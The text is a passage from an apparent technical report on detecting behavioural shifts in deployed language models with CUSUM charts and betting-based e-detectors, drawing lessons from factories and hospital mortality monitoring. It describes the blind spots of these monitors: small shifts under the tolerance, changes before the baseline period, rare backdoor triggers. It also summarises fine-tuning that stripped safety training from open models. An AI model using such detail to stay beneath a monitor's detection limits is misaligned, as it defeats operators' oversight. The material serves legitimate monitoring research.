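These figures are all calculated, not measured on a language model, and they treat evidence from yes/no verdicts as if it accumulated continuously. This approximation should cause little error when the shift is small. For example, the Brownian model assumes that evidence falls before the change as fast as it rises afterwards, whereas in the three-point example it falls at 0.0043 and rises at 0.0046. Using 0.0043 in the run-length formula shortens the delay by less than 2%. For normally and exponentially distributed observations, Ramtin and colleagues proved that approximations of this kind become exact as the shift shrinks and γ grows. The table also assumes that the operator tuned the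 CUSUM to the true shift.

### Why Lorden's formula overstates the delay

At γ = 100,000, the last column of the table is too high by a factor of about two for the three-point shift and about six for the half-point shift. Lorden's result is correct, but it describes the limit as γ grows while the shift stays fixed. For the three-point shift, γ would have to be around 10^28 for the formula's excess to fall to a tenth of its prediction.

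The discrepancy comes from the limit. According to the run-length formula, e^h is close to γ × I, so the limit needed is about ln(γI), well below ln γ when I is small. When each verdict barely moves the sum, neighbouring values of the sum are nearly the same, and 100,000 verdicts contain far fewer than 100,000 separate opportunities for a false alarm. A better approximation to the delay is therefore

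(ln(γI) − 1) / I

For very small shifts, Lorden's formula gives impossible answers. With a shift of 0.4 points and γ = 100,000, it predicts a delay of 131,000 verdicts, although even an unchanged model would set off the alarm after 100,000 on average. The Brownian formula gives 18,000. (The continuous-time paper examines this range because an adversary who knows γ can choose a shift within it.)

The same discrepancy affects how operators should set their limits. Halme and Koivunen show that a CUSUM with limit h has an average run length of at least e^h, so setting h = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. For the three-point shift and γ = 100,000, that would mean a limit of 11.5 instead of 6.15. By the Brownian formulas, the average run length would then be about 22 million verdicts, over 200 times the target, and the delay would double to 2,300. Setting the limit by simulation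 avoids this extra delay, and *gridcp* (2026), a Python package for change detection, includes routines for it.

### A long average wait is not a promise of silence

A run length of 100,000 verdicts is a mean, so a false alarm can come much sooner. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes a test that has probability 1/γ of a false alarm at each step. Its average run length is exactly γ, and it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. With γ = 100,000 and 1,000 verdicts a day, the probability of at least one false alarm is 10% in the first 10 days, 63% in the first 100, and 97% in the first year. A CUSUM with a large γ behaves much the same way.

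Other detectors can meet the same requirement but behave much worse. A rule that sounds the alarm at the first verdict half the time, and otherwise waits for 200,000 verdicts, also has an average run length of about 100,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) excludes such rules by also requiring that the probability of a false alarm within the first n verdicts be at most n/γ. With γ = 100,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 10,000 verdicts can be at most 10%.

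An operator can also control the probability of any false alarm over a fixed period, with a moderate increase in detection delay. Keeping that probability at 5% over a year of 365,000 verdicts requires a CUSUM with a γ of about 7.1 million. The three-point shift then takes about 2,000 verdicts to detect and the one-point shift about 13,400, roughly twice the delays at γ = 100,000. The guarantee doesn't extend beyond the year. The *gridcp* paper likewise notes that a limit simulated for a stream of a given length controls the false-alarm probability only over that length.

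Detection takes longer if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must be controlled. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes a way to do this by giving later change points less and less weight, so that the weights add up to one. With the weights in the paper's example, evidence for a change at verdict ν may have to climb an extra ln(ν(ν + 1)) before an alarm. That could add 5,000 verdicts to the delay if the three-point shift began at verdict 100,000, and more if it began later. Monitoring that runs for years needs to stay sensitive, so it is usually more practical to control the average run length or the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period.

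After a false alarm, the operator normally investigates and restarts the detector, so the number of false alarms matters more than the time to the first one. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) proposes capping the expected number of false alarms per observation. With a cap of one per 100,000 verdicts, an operator who collects 1,000 verdicts a day should expect at most three or four false alarms a year.

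### Watching many values at once

A single approval rate can hide a change confined to one topic. Suppose the operator divides the reference set into 20 topics, such as honesty, treatment of animals and end-of-life decisions, and runs a CUSUM on each. Because false-alarm rates add up, each chart must average 20 times longer between false alarms to keep the overall rate the same.

Charting the 20 topics separately adds little delay if each topic gets 1,000 verdicts a day. Keeping the overall rate at one false alarm per 100 days requires γ = 2 million on each chart, which raises the delay for a three-point shift in one topic from 1.1 days to 1.8. But this takes 20,000 verdicts a day. If the total stays at 1,000, each topic gets 50, and the same shift takes 22 days to detect. Almost all of the extra delay comes from dividing the verdicts rather than from the stricter limits.

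Pooling the topics into one chart doesn't solve the problem when only one topic changes. A three-point shift in one topic out of 20 moves the overall rate by only 0.15 points, and the pooled chart would take 43 days on average to signal it, with a false alarm every 100 days. If all 20 topics shift by three points, the pooled chart signals in about a day. An operator who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can run both a pooled chart and separate topic charts.

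Some detectors combine evidence across streams. Halme and Koivunen compared six of them on 100 simulated streams, changing 1, 25, 50 or all 100 streams while keeping the total evidence for the change constant. Methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one changed, and lost their advantage as more streams changed. Not knowing the size of the shift in each stream raises the lower bound on any method's worst-case delay. For K streams, the numerator of the bound is about ln γ + (K/2) ln ln γ instead of ln γ. With 20 streams and γ = 100,000, the added term is 24, compared with 11.5 for ln γ. Such bounds are exact only for very large γ, but they suggest that uncertainty about where a shift will appear can add more delay than the false-alarm requirement.

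*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) simulates a monitor that tests 20 links between components of a network in 151 overlapping time windows. Each test was strict, but its limit was suited to a single comparison, so 90% of the runs without any change produced a false alarm. Stricter rules reduced this to 10%, but the strictest missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

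When the operator also wants to know which topics changed, a natural measure of error is the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no method with a finite average run length can usefully limit this rate in the worst case. If nothing ever changes, someone who waits for the first alarm will eventually get one, and every change reported at that moment is false. They propose limiting the error relative to the expected length of monitoring instead. In their experiments with 100 streams, they allowed a false discovery rate of 5% over 400 observations. A single stream had to reach a Shiryaev–Roberts value of 800,000 to count as changed, but ten streams all counted if each reached 80,000 at the same time. A shift that affects many topics is therefore easier to locate than a shift of the same size in one.

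### Weighing a false alarm against a late one

The average run length also affects how likely an alarm is to be real. If a three-point shift occurs once a year, an operator with γ = 100,000 and 1,000 verdicts a day gets one true alarm for every three or four false ones, and staff may well stop taking the alarms seriously. With γ = 1,000,000, nearly three in four alarms are real, but detection takes half a day longer.

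Albert Shiryaev put both errors on one scale in the 1960s. In his formulation, which Halme and Koivunen describe, the operator minimises the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay. A similar calculation works for monitoring that restarts after each alarm. Let c be the cost of a false alarm, measured in verdicts given by a shifted model before anyone notices, and let ρ be the probability per verdict that a shift begins. The average cost per verdict is c/γ for false alarms plus ρ times the delay. With the approximation (ln(γI) − 1)/I for the delay, the total is smallest when

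γ = cI/ρ

Suppose a false alarm does as much harm as two days of an undetected three-point shift, and such a shift begins once a year. Then c is 2,000, ρ is 1/365,000, and the best γ is about 3.4 million verdicts, or one false alarm every nine years. The delay is 1.9 days. If a false alarm did only a tenth as much harm, the best γ would be a tenth as large, but the delay would fall only to 1.4 days. Rough estimates of these harms are therefore good enough for a shift of this size.

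The calculation assumes that each day of delay does the same amount of harm. If harm compounds, a penalty that grows exponentially with delay fits better. H. V. Poor showed in 1998 that the best detector for such a penalty is a modified CUSUM that adds a small constant to the sum at every step, which triggers the alarm sooner.

Estimates of delay can be too optimistic if they leave out the changes a detector missed. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests monitoring for models that predict patients' risks, notes this problem in its own results, where a stricter limit misses some changes altogether and those runs are left out of the average delay. In one group of patients, the strictest limit eliminated false alarms, but the paper cautions that this is not automatically the best choice, because a degraded model keeps scoring patients during the longer delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*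 (2026), which applies a CUSUM to text from language models, avoids the bias by counting every miss as the longest possible delay. Its best detector took about 12 tokens (words or parts of words) on average to signal that a model had begun to make things up. Hallucination is a much larger change than a small shift in verdicts, so this result is weak evidence of how quickly a monitor could detect such a shift.

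Some operators will find it easier to set a deadline for detection than to judge how much a false alarm matters. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reverses Lorden's problem by fixing the required delay and minimising the frequency of false alarms. By the Brownian formulas, an operator with 1,000 verdicts a day who wants to detect a one-point shift within a week on average must accept a false alarm about every 208 days. For a half-point shift, the same deadline means a false alarm every 23 days.

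## Can false alarms be controlled without a model of the answers?

A CUSUM keeps false alarms to the intended rate only if the operator knows the baseline distribution of verdicts and the verdicts are independent. Both conditions may fail for a language model's answers. The operator has only an estimate of the baseline, a judge model's scores rarely follow a textbook distribution, and neighbouring answers can be correlated, for example when a router sends a whole evening's questions to a different model. Newer methods based on betting require much less, in the simplest case only an upper limit on the average score while nothing has changed.

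### Why a daily significance test misleads

An operator who distrusts the CUSUM's assumptions might run an ordinary significance test every evening and raise an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing has changed, so each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each test uses only that day's verdicts, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

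If each test uses all the verdicts so far, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than with independent tests, because the tests overlap. With equal daily batches, it is about 14% after five days, 19% after ten and 37% after 100, and a false alarm is certain if testing continues indefinitely. Other designs can be worse. One rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

The mistake is old and common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about it to William Feller, who noticed it in research on extrasensory perception in 1940. The paper also cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

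Dividing the 5% among the planned tests restores the guarantee only if the operator fixes the number of tests in advance, and monitoring has no planned end. Vaccine-safety programmes, which also check accumulating data repeatedly, use sequential tests for this reason.

### Betting against the baseline

Ramdas and colleagues explain the alternative as a betting game. Suppose an operator starts with one dollar and bets on a model's verdicts against a bookmaker who believes nothing has changed. At baseline, 10% of verdicts are "permissible", so fair odds on "permissible" are nine to one. Before each verdict, the operator stakes one-thirtieth of their current money on "permissible". A win multiplies the money by 1 + 9/30 = 1.3, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − 1/30 ≈ 0.967.

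These factors are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 10% to 13%, and a larger stake corresponds to a larger suspected rise. They average 1 while the model is unchanged, so no staking plan makes money on average. If the operator gets rich anyway, the bookmaker's belief is probably wrong.

The operator's money is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and that, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when the operator stops. In the CUSUM example, the first two of the eighteen verdicts are not "permissible" and reduce the operator's dollar to $0.93. The third is "permissible" and raises it to $1.21. After all eighteen verdicts, four of which were "permissible", the operator has $1.78.

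To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below α = 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the starting dollar has grown to 1/α, or $20. If 16 of every 100 verdicts were "permissible", the dollar would grow to $3.86 after 100 verdicts, $14.90 after 200 and $57 after 300, so the alarm would come during the third hundred. If the true share of "permissible" verdicts were 13% from the start, the alarm would take between 650 and 710 verdicts on average.

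The limit of 1/α comes from *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If nothing has changed, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof is short:

1. Let the operator stop betting as soon as the money reaches 1/α, or after n verdicts if it has not done so by then.
2. Every bet is fair, and stopping cannot turn fair bets into profitable ones, so the expected amount of money at that point is at most 1.
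3. Let p be the probability that the money reached 1/α within n verdicts. In those cases the operator has at least 1/α, and in all other cases at least zero. The expected amount is therefore at least p/α.
4. So p/α ≤ 1, which means p ≤ α. This is true for every n, so it also covers monitoring that never ends.

The operator can therefore check the results after every verdict, stop early, or continue because the results look interesting, and the probability of a false alarm is still at most 5%. It is usually a little lower, because the money tends to jump past the limit instead of landing exactly on it.

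### What the operator needs to know

The same bet works for scores that are not yes/no. Suppose a judge model rates the permissiveness of each answer from 0 to 1, and the average rating at baseline is at most m. After a rating x, the operator multiplies the money by

1 + λ(x/m − 1)

where λ, the stake, is between 0 and 1. The average of this factor is at most 1 whenever the average rating is at most m, whatever the shape of the distribution. With yes/no verdicts, m = 0.10 and λ = 1/30, it gives the familiar 1.3 and 0.967.

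Ville's inequality requires only that each rating's expected value, given everything before it, is at most m. The verdicts do not have to be independent, and their average can vary. For example, a model whose share of "permissible" verdicts drifts between 8% and 10% satisfies the condition.

An operator who does not know the size of the shift can split the dollar equally among several bets, such as three with stakes suited to 11.5%, 13% and 20%. The total is still an e-process, and it is never less than a third of what the best bet would have earned with the whole dollar. In log-likelihood units, the loss is at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1, which delays detection of a three-point shift by at most about 240 verdicts.

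The operator can also use past verdicts to choose each stake, as long as they set it before the next verdict arrives. Ramdas and colleagues warn against ever staking everything. An operator who loses it all has nothing left to bet, so no later evidence can raise an alarm.

### Restarting the bet at every possible change point

A single e-process is poorly suited to long monitoring because it never resets, so the evidence against a shift that it accumulates at baseline offsets later evidence for one. After 1,000 verdicts at baseline, an e-process that started at 1 has typically fallen to about 0.01.

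Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, instead give the operator a new dollar before every verdict. Each dollar goes into its own account, and the detector's statistic is the total across accounts. The account opened at the change point has no earlier losses to recover. The total follows the Shiryaev–Roberts formula, but the factor for each verdict can be any non-negative quantity whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1 while nothing has changed. It doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio between two known distributions.

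An *e-detector* is any non-negative statistic whose expected value, whenever the operator stops, is at most the expected number of verdicts so far. In the betting story, this means the operator cannot expect to hold more than the total paid in. An alarm limit of 1/α therefore gives an average run length of at least 1/α before a false alarm. The argument is the same as for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, but it does not require a known baseline distribution or independent verdicts.

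Shin and colleagues also describe a CUSUM version that uses only the largest account. The largest account can never exceed the total, so at the same limit the version that uses the total signals at least as early. They recommend using the total when the operator cannot simulate the baseline well enough to find a lower limit for the CUSUM version.

The guarantee adds little delay when the stake suits the shift. For a rise from 10% to 13% and an average run length of 100,000, the e-detector's worst-case delay is about 1,200 verdicts under the Brownian approximation, compared with 1,100 for a perfectly tuned CUSUM. Shin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated yes/no data whose rate rose from 50% to 60%, with an average run length of 500. The worst average delay was 91 observations for a CUSUM given both rates and 124 for a generalised likelihood ratio detector. The e-detector's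 delay fell between these, although it was given only a range for the new rate, from 51% to 99%. However, the simulation used independent observations and a ten-point shift, which is not small.

They also applied the method to messier data, the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. The margins varied with injuries and form, and the detector assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average had been −1 or worse. It signalled an improvement on 10 March 2015, in the season when the star player LeBron James returned. At the same limit, the version that uses only the largest account took eleven months longer.

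### Which changes can any method detect?

These e-detectors require the operator to specify in advance which distributions count as unchanged and which as changed. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove that requirement in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. Their detector runs a separate set of bets against every distribution that could have held from the start, and it raises an alarm only when all the totals have passed the limit. Suppose a model's share of "permissible" verdicts was 10% for months and is now 13%. The recent verdicts are evidence against a constant rate of 10%, the older ones are evidence against a constant 13%, and with enough data both periods are evidence against any constant rate in between.

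The guarantee on average run length therefore holds without a baseline or a guess about the direction of the shift. But the method needs enough verdicts from the model in its original state. If the model changed before monitoring began, its verdicts will look stable and the method will miss the change, so an operator who has a trustworthy baseline should use it.

Ramdas has worked out exactly which changes are detectable when observations are independent. Here, "detectable" means that a detector can limit early false alarms while its delay becomes negligible compared with γ as γ grows. A set of changed distributions is detectable against a set of acceptable ones if and only if there is a list of yes/no checks, each using a finite number of verdicts, such that under every changed distribution at least one check returns yes more often than it does under any acceptable distribution. The list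 may be infinite, as long as its items can be numbered. For detectable changes, the delay need only grow with the logarithm of γ.

When no bet against the acceptable distributions can grow, the detection delay is at least γ/2 for any method. If an operator accepts any share from 8% to 12%, no detector designed for that range can reliably detect a move from 9% to 11%. Detectors also cannot detect a change that does not affect the scores, such as the model reaching the same verdicts for worse reasons.

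### An audit of Llama, Gemma and Mistral

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applied betting to real models. The test is meant for a company that keeps fine-tuning a model after testing it, or a regulator who has certified a model and can now access it only through an API.

The auditor sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current model, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1. The two hypotheses are

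H₀: D ≤ ε (the distributions of scores differ by no more than the tolerance)

H₁: D > ε (they differ by more)

where D is a distance between the two distributions. If the baseline model's answer scores b and the current model's scores b′, the auditor multiplies the money by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The function φ is a small neural network that the auditor trains on earlier batches to tell the two models' scores apart. Its output stays strictly between −½ and ½, so the factor is always positive. D is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all networks of this kind. If D is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε. The average factor is therefore at most 1, and Ville's inequality applies.

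In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to zero and scored answers for toxicity with Perspective API, a program that estimates how many readers would find a text toxic. They removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters by fine-tuning them on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints of each model during fine-tuning and compared every checkpoint with the original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts and α = 5%.

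For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect checkpoints further away. Results for the other two models were similar. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. They ran that comparison only 24 times per model, so the proof supports the 5% limit more strongly than the experiment does.

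They also repeated a conventional two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for Llama 3 and Gemma and in none for Mistral, while the betting test gave 4.2% for Llama 3 and none for the others. With 24 runs, 8.3% is two runs and 4.2% is one, too few to compare the tests reliably. The conventional test's false alarm rate is also lower than 160 repeated tests would normally produce, possibly because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, which makes them more alike than the test assumes.

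These results are not evidence about ethics, because the experiments covered only toxicity and translation. The corrupted models had also lost their safety training, a more drastic change than a slight shift in moral verdicts. Richter and colleagues caution that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger.

The test also compares two models from a fixed starting time. If the current model changes halfway through, the test's betting money may already have dwindled by then. Shin and colleagues show that e-detectors can start a new two-sample bet of this general kind at every step.

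### What a tolerance does

With ε = 0 and enough data, the test will eventually detect any difference in the scores, including harmless ones. Richter and colleagues suggest setting ε to the distance the scores move under a change that the auditor considers harmless. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, which control how random and how long its answers are, moved the scores a distance of 0.0038. Fine-tuning it to refuse less moved them 0.076.

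They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to producing toxic text, such as translation and mathematics. With ε = 0.0038 and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five models in every run. As ε rose towards 0.076, the detection rates fell to zero. A model tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic of all, more toxic than the one tuned to refuse less.

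The result can depend on which variation is treated as harmless. For translation, the researchers set ε to the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. For the smaller Llama 3, this distance was 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a better translator, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, worked examples had a much larger effect, so ε was 0.0604. The test then found no significant difference from the larger Aya model in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was more than 50% higher. The distances are also uncertain, because some estimates kept rising as the researchers added data.

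With yes/no verdicts, the test can also miss shifts larger than the tolerance. For these verdicts, D is almost exactly the difference between the two models' shares of "permissible" verdicts, so ε = 0.01 should allow a difference of one percentage point. But dividing by e^ε subtracts 0.01 units of evidence on every prompt. If the shares are 10% and 13% and the two models' answers are independent, even the best bet gains only about 0.0022. The auditor's money therefore shrinks, and the test will probably never detect this shift, which is three times the tolerance. The current model's share would have to reach about 17% before the money tended to grow. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects differences above the tolerance only if the bets grow fast enough, and no network can meet that condition when the shares are 10% and 13%. The problem is less severe when each model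 nearly always gives the same verdict if asked again, because most disagreements between the models then come from the shift.

For yes/no verdicts, a safer way to build in a tolerance is to raise the highest share that counts as unchanged. The table shows how much this lengthens detection delays for an e-detector tuned to 13%, with an average run length of 100,000. The delays are Brownian approximations.

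| Highest acceptable share | Evidence per verdict at 13% | Worst-case delay, in verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0046 | 1,200 |
| 11% | 0.0019 | 2,400 |
| 12% | 0.00046 | 7,200 |

Tolerating one extra point doubles the delay, and tolerating two multiplies it by six. Before looking at the data, the operator has to decide how much leniency is harmless, which is both a moral and a statistical judgment.

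### When verdicts depend on one another

Xie argues that a deployed language model's outputs depend on one another, because users adapt their questions to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the conversation. Methods that treat observations as interchangeable are therefore hard to justify, and a monitor should look for a change in the distribution of scores given the past. E-processes suit this task because their guarantee is also stated given the past.

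A reference set removes some of the dependence between answers. If the operator draws questions from it at random and asks each one in a fresh conversation, earlier answers cannot influence later ones through the chat history. Changes on the provider's side can still make answers dependent. Suppose routing makes the share of "permissible" verdicts 7% on some days and 13% on others, at random, with an average of 10%. An operator who bets after every verdict with a limit of m = 0.10 loses the false-alarm guarantee, because the expected score is above the limit throughout a 13% day. At 1,000 verdicts a day, one such day typically multiplies a running bet by about 100.

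Raising m to 0.13 restores the guarantee but greatly weakens the detector, because an overall rise of three points would still leave half the days at 10%. The operator can instead bet once a day, using that day's average as a single score. If nobody can predict which kind of day comes next, the expected daily score is 10% and the guarantee holds. But a three-point rise then gives only about a twentieth as much evidence per day as with independent verdicts. With one false alarm per 100 days, the detection delay grows from a little over a day to roughly two weeks.

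Another option is to model the dependence, as Saha and Ramdas do with a detector for yes/no data in which each observation depends on the one before. Their detector would not fit the routing example, where a whole day's verdicts share a cause. Richter and colleagues ask the baseline model the same questions on the same day, which helps with causes that affect both models equally, such as an update to the scoring program. This doubles the number of queries and works only while the baseline model is still available.

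## What have factories, hospitals and drug safety programmes learned?

A well-chosen control limit makes chance false alarms rare, but it does not protect against a bad baseline, a change in how people collect the data, or a mistaken response to an alarm. Factories, hospitals and vaccine programmes have run into all of these problems. Their experience is with machine parts and patients, so what follows about moral verdicts is drawn by analogy rather than from tests.

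### Factories: establishing the baseline

Industrial statisticians divide monitoring into two phases. In Phase I they collect a fixed set of measurements, keep them in time order, and study them as a whole to learn how much the process varies when nothing is wrong. In Phase II they compare new measurements with that baseline. The CUSUM and the EWMA belong to Phase II because they are designed to detect shifts quickly, and speed does not matter in a record that is already complete. Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues point out in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (2014) that most research on control charts concerns Phase II and assumes a sound baseline.

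Phase I relies on a distinction that goes back to Shewhart. *Common-cause* variation is built into the process, like the randomness in a language model's answers. An *assignable cause* is specific and removable, such as a faulty batch of raw material or, for a model, a router that sent every question to a smaller model one evening. Engineers try to find and remove the measurements affected by assignable causes before calculating the baseline.

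Choosing a baseline period is circular, because engineers need to know the normal variation to judge whether a period was stable, but they need a stable period to estimate that variation. Jones-Farmer and colleagues offer practical advice but no general solution. They quote Shewhart's 1939 remark that choosing the baseline sample is usually "the most difficult job of all".

In the running example, suppose the share of "permissible" verdicts rose unnoticed from 10% to 13% halfway through Phase I. The baseline would then be 11.5%, and a model that stayed at 13% would look only 1.5 points too lenient. By the Brownian formulas, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 100,000 verdicts would take about 3,500 verdicts to detect the difference, compared with 1,100 for a baseline of 10%. If the rise came before Phase I began, the chart would treat 13% as normal.

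An operator can look for such a change by charting the daily averages from the baseline period. Limits of three standard deviations are too narrow, because over 100 stable days there is a 24% chance that at least one average will fall outside them. Limits of about 3.5 standard deviations reduce that chance to 5%.

The baseline must also cover enough time. Jones-Farmer and colleagues recommend a period long enough to include both short-term and long-term variation. Ten thousand verdicts collected in one evening give a precise estimate of the model's behaviour that evening. In the earlier routing example, where the share was either 7% or 13% depending on the day, the evening's figure would be three points away from the long-run average, however many verdicts it included. The same number of verdicts spread over a month would reveal the daily variation. (When to renew a baseline depends partly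 on the reference set, which the next section covers.)

In *rational subgrouping*, engineers try to form batches so that an assignable cause creates differences between batches rather than spread within them. An operator who mixed verdicts from several days in one batch would dilute a change that lasted only one day.

Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, add a Phase 0 before Phase I and a Phase III after Phase II. In Phase 0, before any baseline exists, the team decides what to measure and checks the measuring system. In Phase III, it reviews the limits and asks whether the signals so far have mattered in practice. For moral verdicts, Phase 0 would include checking whether the judge model gives the same answer the same score each time. Zwetsloot and colleagues quote Harold Dodge, who worked with Shewhart and described statistical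 quality control as 90% engineering and 10% statistics.

### Looking for a cause before acting

When a chart signals, Zwetsloot and colleagues advise the operator to investigate before deciding whether to act or keep monitoring. The standards organisation ASTM suggests preparing an action plan in advance for causes that have occurred before. Western Electric had learned that unnecessary adjustments can make a process more variable. Similarly, an operator who fine-tunes a model in response to a false alarm may cause a shift.

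The factory rule for alarms with no identifiable cause does not transfer well to deployed models. According to teaching notes from Auburn University, if the operator finds no assignable cause, the signal was a false alarm and the point stays on the chart. That is reasonable when the operator can inspect the machine. A customer who uses a model through an API usually cannot see its weights, routing or system prompt and may be unable to find the cause of a real shift, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the alarm was false.

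### Hospitals: adjusting for risk

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them than a colleague who takes easier cases, even if both are equally skilled. Hospital charts therefore give each patient an expected probability of death, p_t, based on age, diagnosis and similar facts. The *risk-adjusted CUSUM* scores each outcome against that patient's own probability. In the version that Steiner and Woodall recommend, the scores are

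ln(R / (1 − p_t + R p_t)) if the patient dies

ln(1 / (1 − p_t + R p_t)) if the patient survives

The rest works as in Page's CUSUM.

The chart is designed to detect a change in the odds of death, p_t/(1 − p_t), by a factor of R, commonly set to 2. The formula uses odds because a multiple of a probability can exceed one. Doubling a 60% probability would give 120%, while doubling its odds raises the probability to 75%.

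An operator can use the same formula to put very different moral questions on one chart by setting p_t to each question's baseline share of "permissible" answers. The rise from 10% to 13% in the running example multiplies the odds by about 1.34. The table applies that multiple to questions with other baseline shares.

| Share of "permissible" at baseline | Share after the change | Score for "permissible" | Score for any other verdict |
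|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | +0.293 | −0.003 |
| 10% | 13% | +0.262 | −0.034 |
| 50% | 57% | +0.137 | −0.159 |
| 90% | 92% | +0.026 | −0.270 |

A "permissible" verdict adds next to nothing if the model almost always gave that verdict on the question before, and more than ten times as much if it almost never did. Without this adjustment, a day when the operator happened to draw many easy questions could look like a shift.

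The control limit also depends on the mix of risks. Steiner and Woodall's limit of 3.4 was for an expected death rate of 10%. For the same rate of false alarms, they needed a limit of 2.9 at 5% and 1.7 at 1%. An operator who changes the mix of questions should therefore recalculate the limit. Steiner and Woodall also suggest showing surgeons a chart of expected minus observed deaths, which is easier to read than a CUSUM, and using a CUSUM in the background to trigger alarms.

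### A maternity ward's year

The accuracy of risk adjustment depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Sibanda and Sibanda tried to build one for low Apgar scores at their Bristol hospital. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, and a score below 7 at five minutes after birth counts as low. Their model explained less than 1% of the variation, so they discarded it and grouped the births by whether the mother had given birth before. The baseline rate of low scores for 2001 to 2004 was 0.60% for first-time mothers and 0.29% for other mothers. This grouping is cruder than a risk model, and it leaves fewer births for each chart.

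They then ran the charts on the records for 2005 as if each birth had just happened. There were 27 low scores in 4,028 births, about ten more than expected from the baseline rate. The charts gave four upward alarms, two in each group, the earliest after four low scores in 393 births.

These results are less impressive than they look because the limits were low. Sibanda and Sibanda chose them deliberately, since low Apgar scores are rare and a higher limit could have let the ward slip back to its old rate unnoticed. Based on their simulated run lengths, an unchanged ward would produce between one and two upward alarms in a year with this many births, so four is only modestly more than expected. The total number of low scores is somewhat stronger evidence, because an unchanged ward would record 27 or more in about one year out of forty.

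The study also shows that the period after an alarm can be misleading. In the four stretches that ended in an alarm, 0.96% of births had low scores (21 out of 2,198). After the last alarm in each group, the rate was 0.33% (6 out of 1,830), which is below the baseline. Nobody received these alarms in 2005, because the researchers analysed the records afterwards. If managers had received them and ordered extra training, the training would have appeared to cut the rate by two-thirds.

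### Regression to the mean

The explanation is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. An alarm goes off when recent results are unusually bad, and part of any unusual run is chance, which is unlikely to repeat. Suppose a model that averages ten "permissible" verdicts per batch of 100 gives 20 in one batch by chance and sets off a Shewhart chart. The next batch will contain ten on average even if the operator does nothing. An operator who rewrites the system prompt after the alarm may credit the new prompt for the fall.

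The same effect applies to real shifts. A chart is most likely to signal when chance has added to the change, so the verdicts that triggered the alarm tend to make the shift look larger than it is. An operator should estimate its size from verdicts collected after the alarm.

England's national system of mortality alerts shows how hard it can be to separate this effect from a real improvement. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has run risk-adjusted CUSUMs on death rates for 122 diagnoses and procedures at every general hospital trust (a trust runs one or more hospitals). Early on, the system helped trigger an investigation of Stafford Hospital that found severe failings in emergency care.

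*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) examined death rates before and after 172 alerts. The relative risk of death, which is the number of deaths divided by the number expected, rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert, then fell by 61% over nine months. On their own, these figures suggest that the alerts saved many lives.

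The timing suggests otherwise. Hospitals usually received the alert letter three months after the chart crossed its limit, and the researchers expected improvements to take about nine months. But average monthly deaths for the condition in question fell from 3.77 in the last quarter before the alert to 2.49 in the next quarter, before most hospitals had received a letter. The expected number was about 1.9 to 2.0 a month throughout. Cecil and colleagues note that hospitals may have been watching their own figures and acted early, but they could not rule out regression to the mean because they had no comparison group of alerts to which nobody responded.

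### How many alerts were due to chance?

The Imperial team set a very high limit, so that each chart had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. But about 135 trusts had 122 charts each, and those roughly 16,500 charts would produce about 16 false alarms a year. Cecil and colleagues estimated that up to 49 of the 255 alerts (19%) over the three years of the study could have been due to chance. They add that the true share may be higher, because the estimate assumes that all trusts have the same underlying death rate for each condition. If a trust's underlying rate is somewhat high, a smaller chance increase in deaths is enough to trigger an alert.

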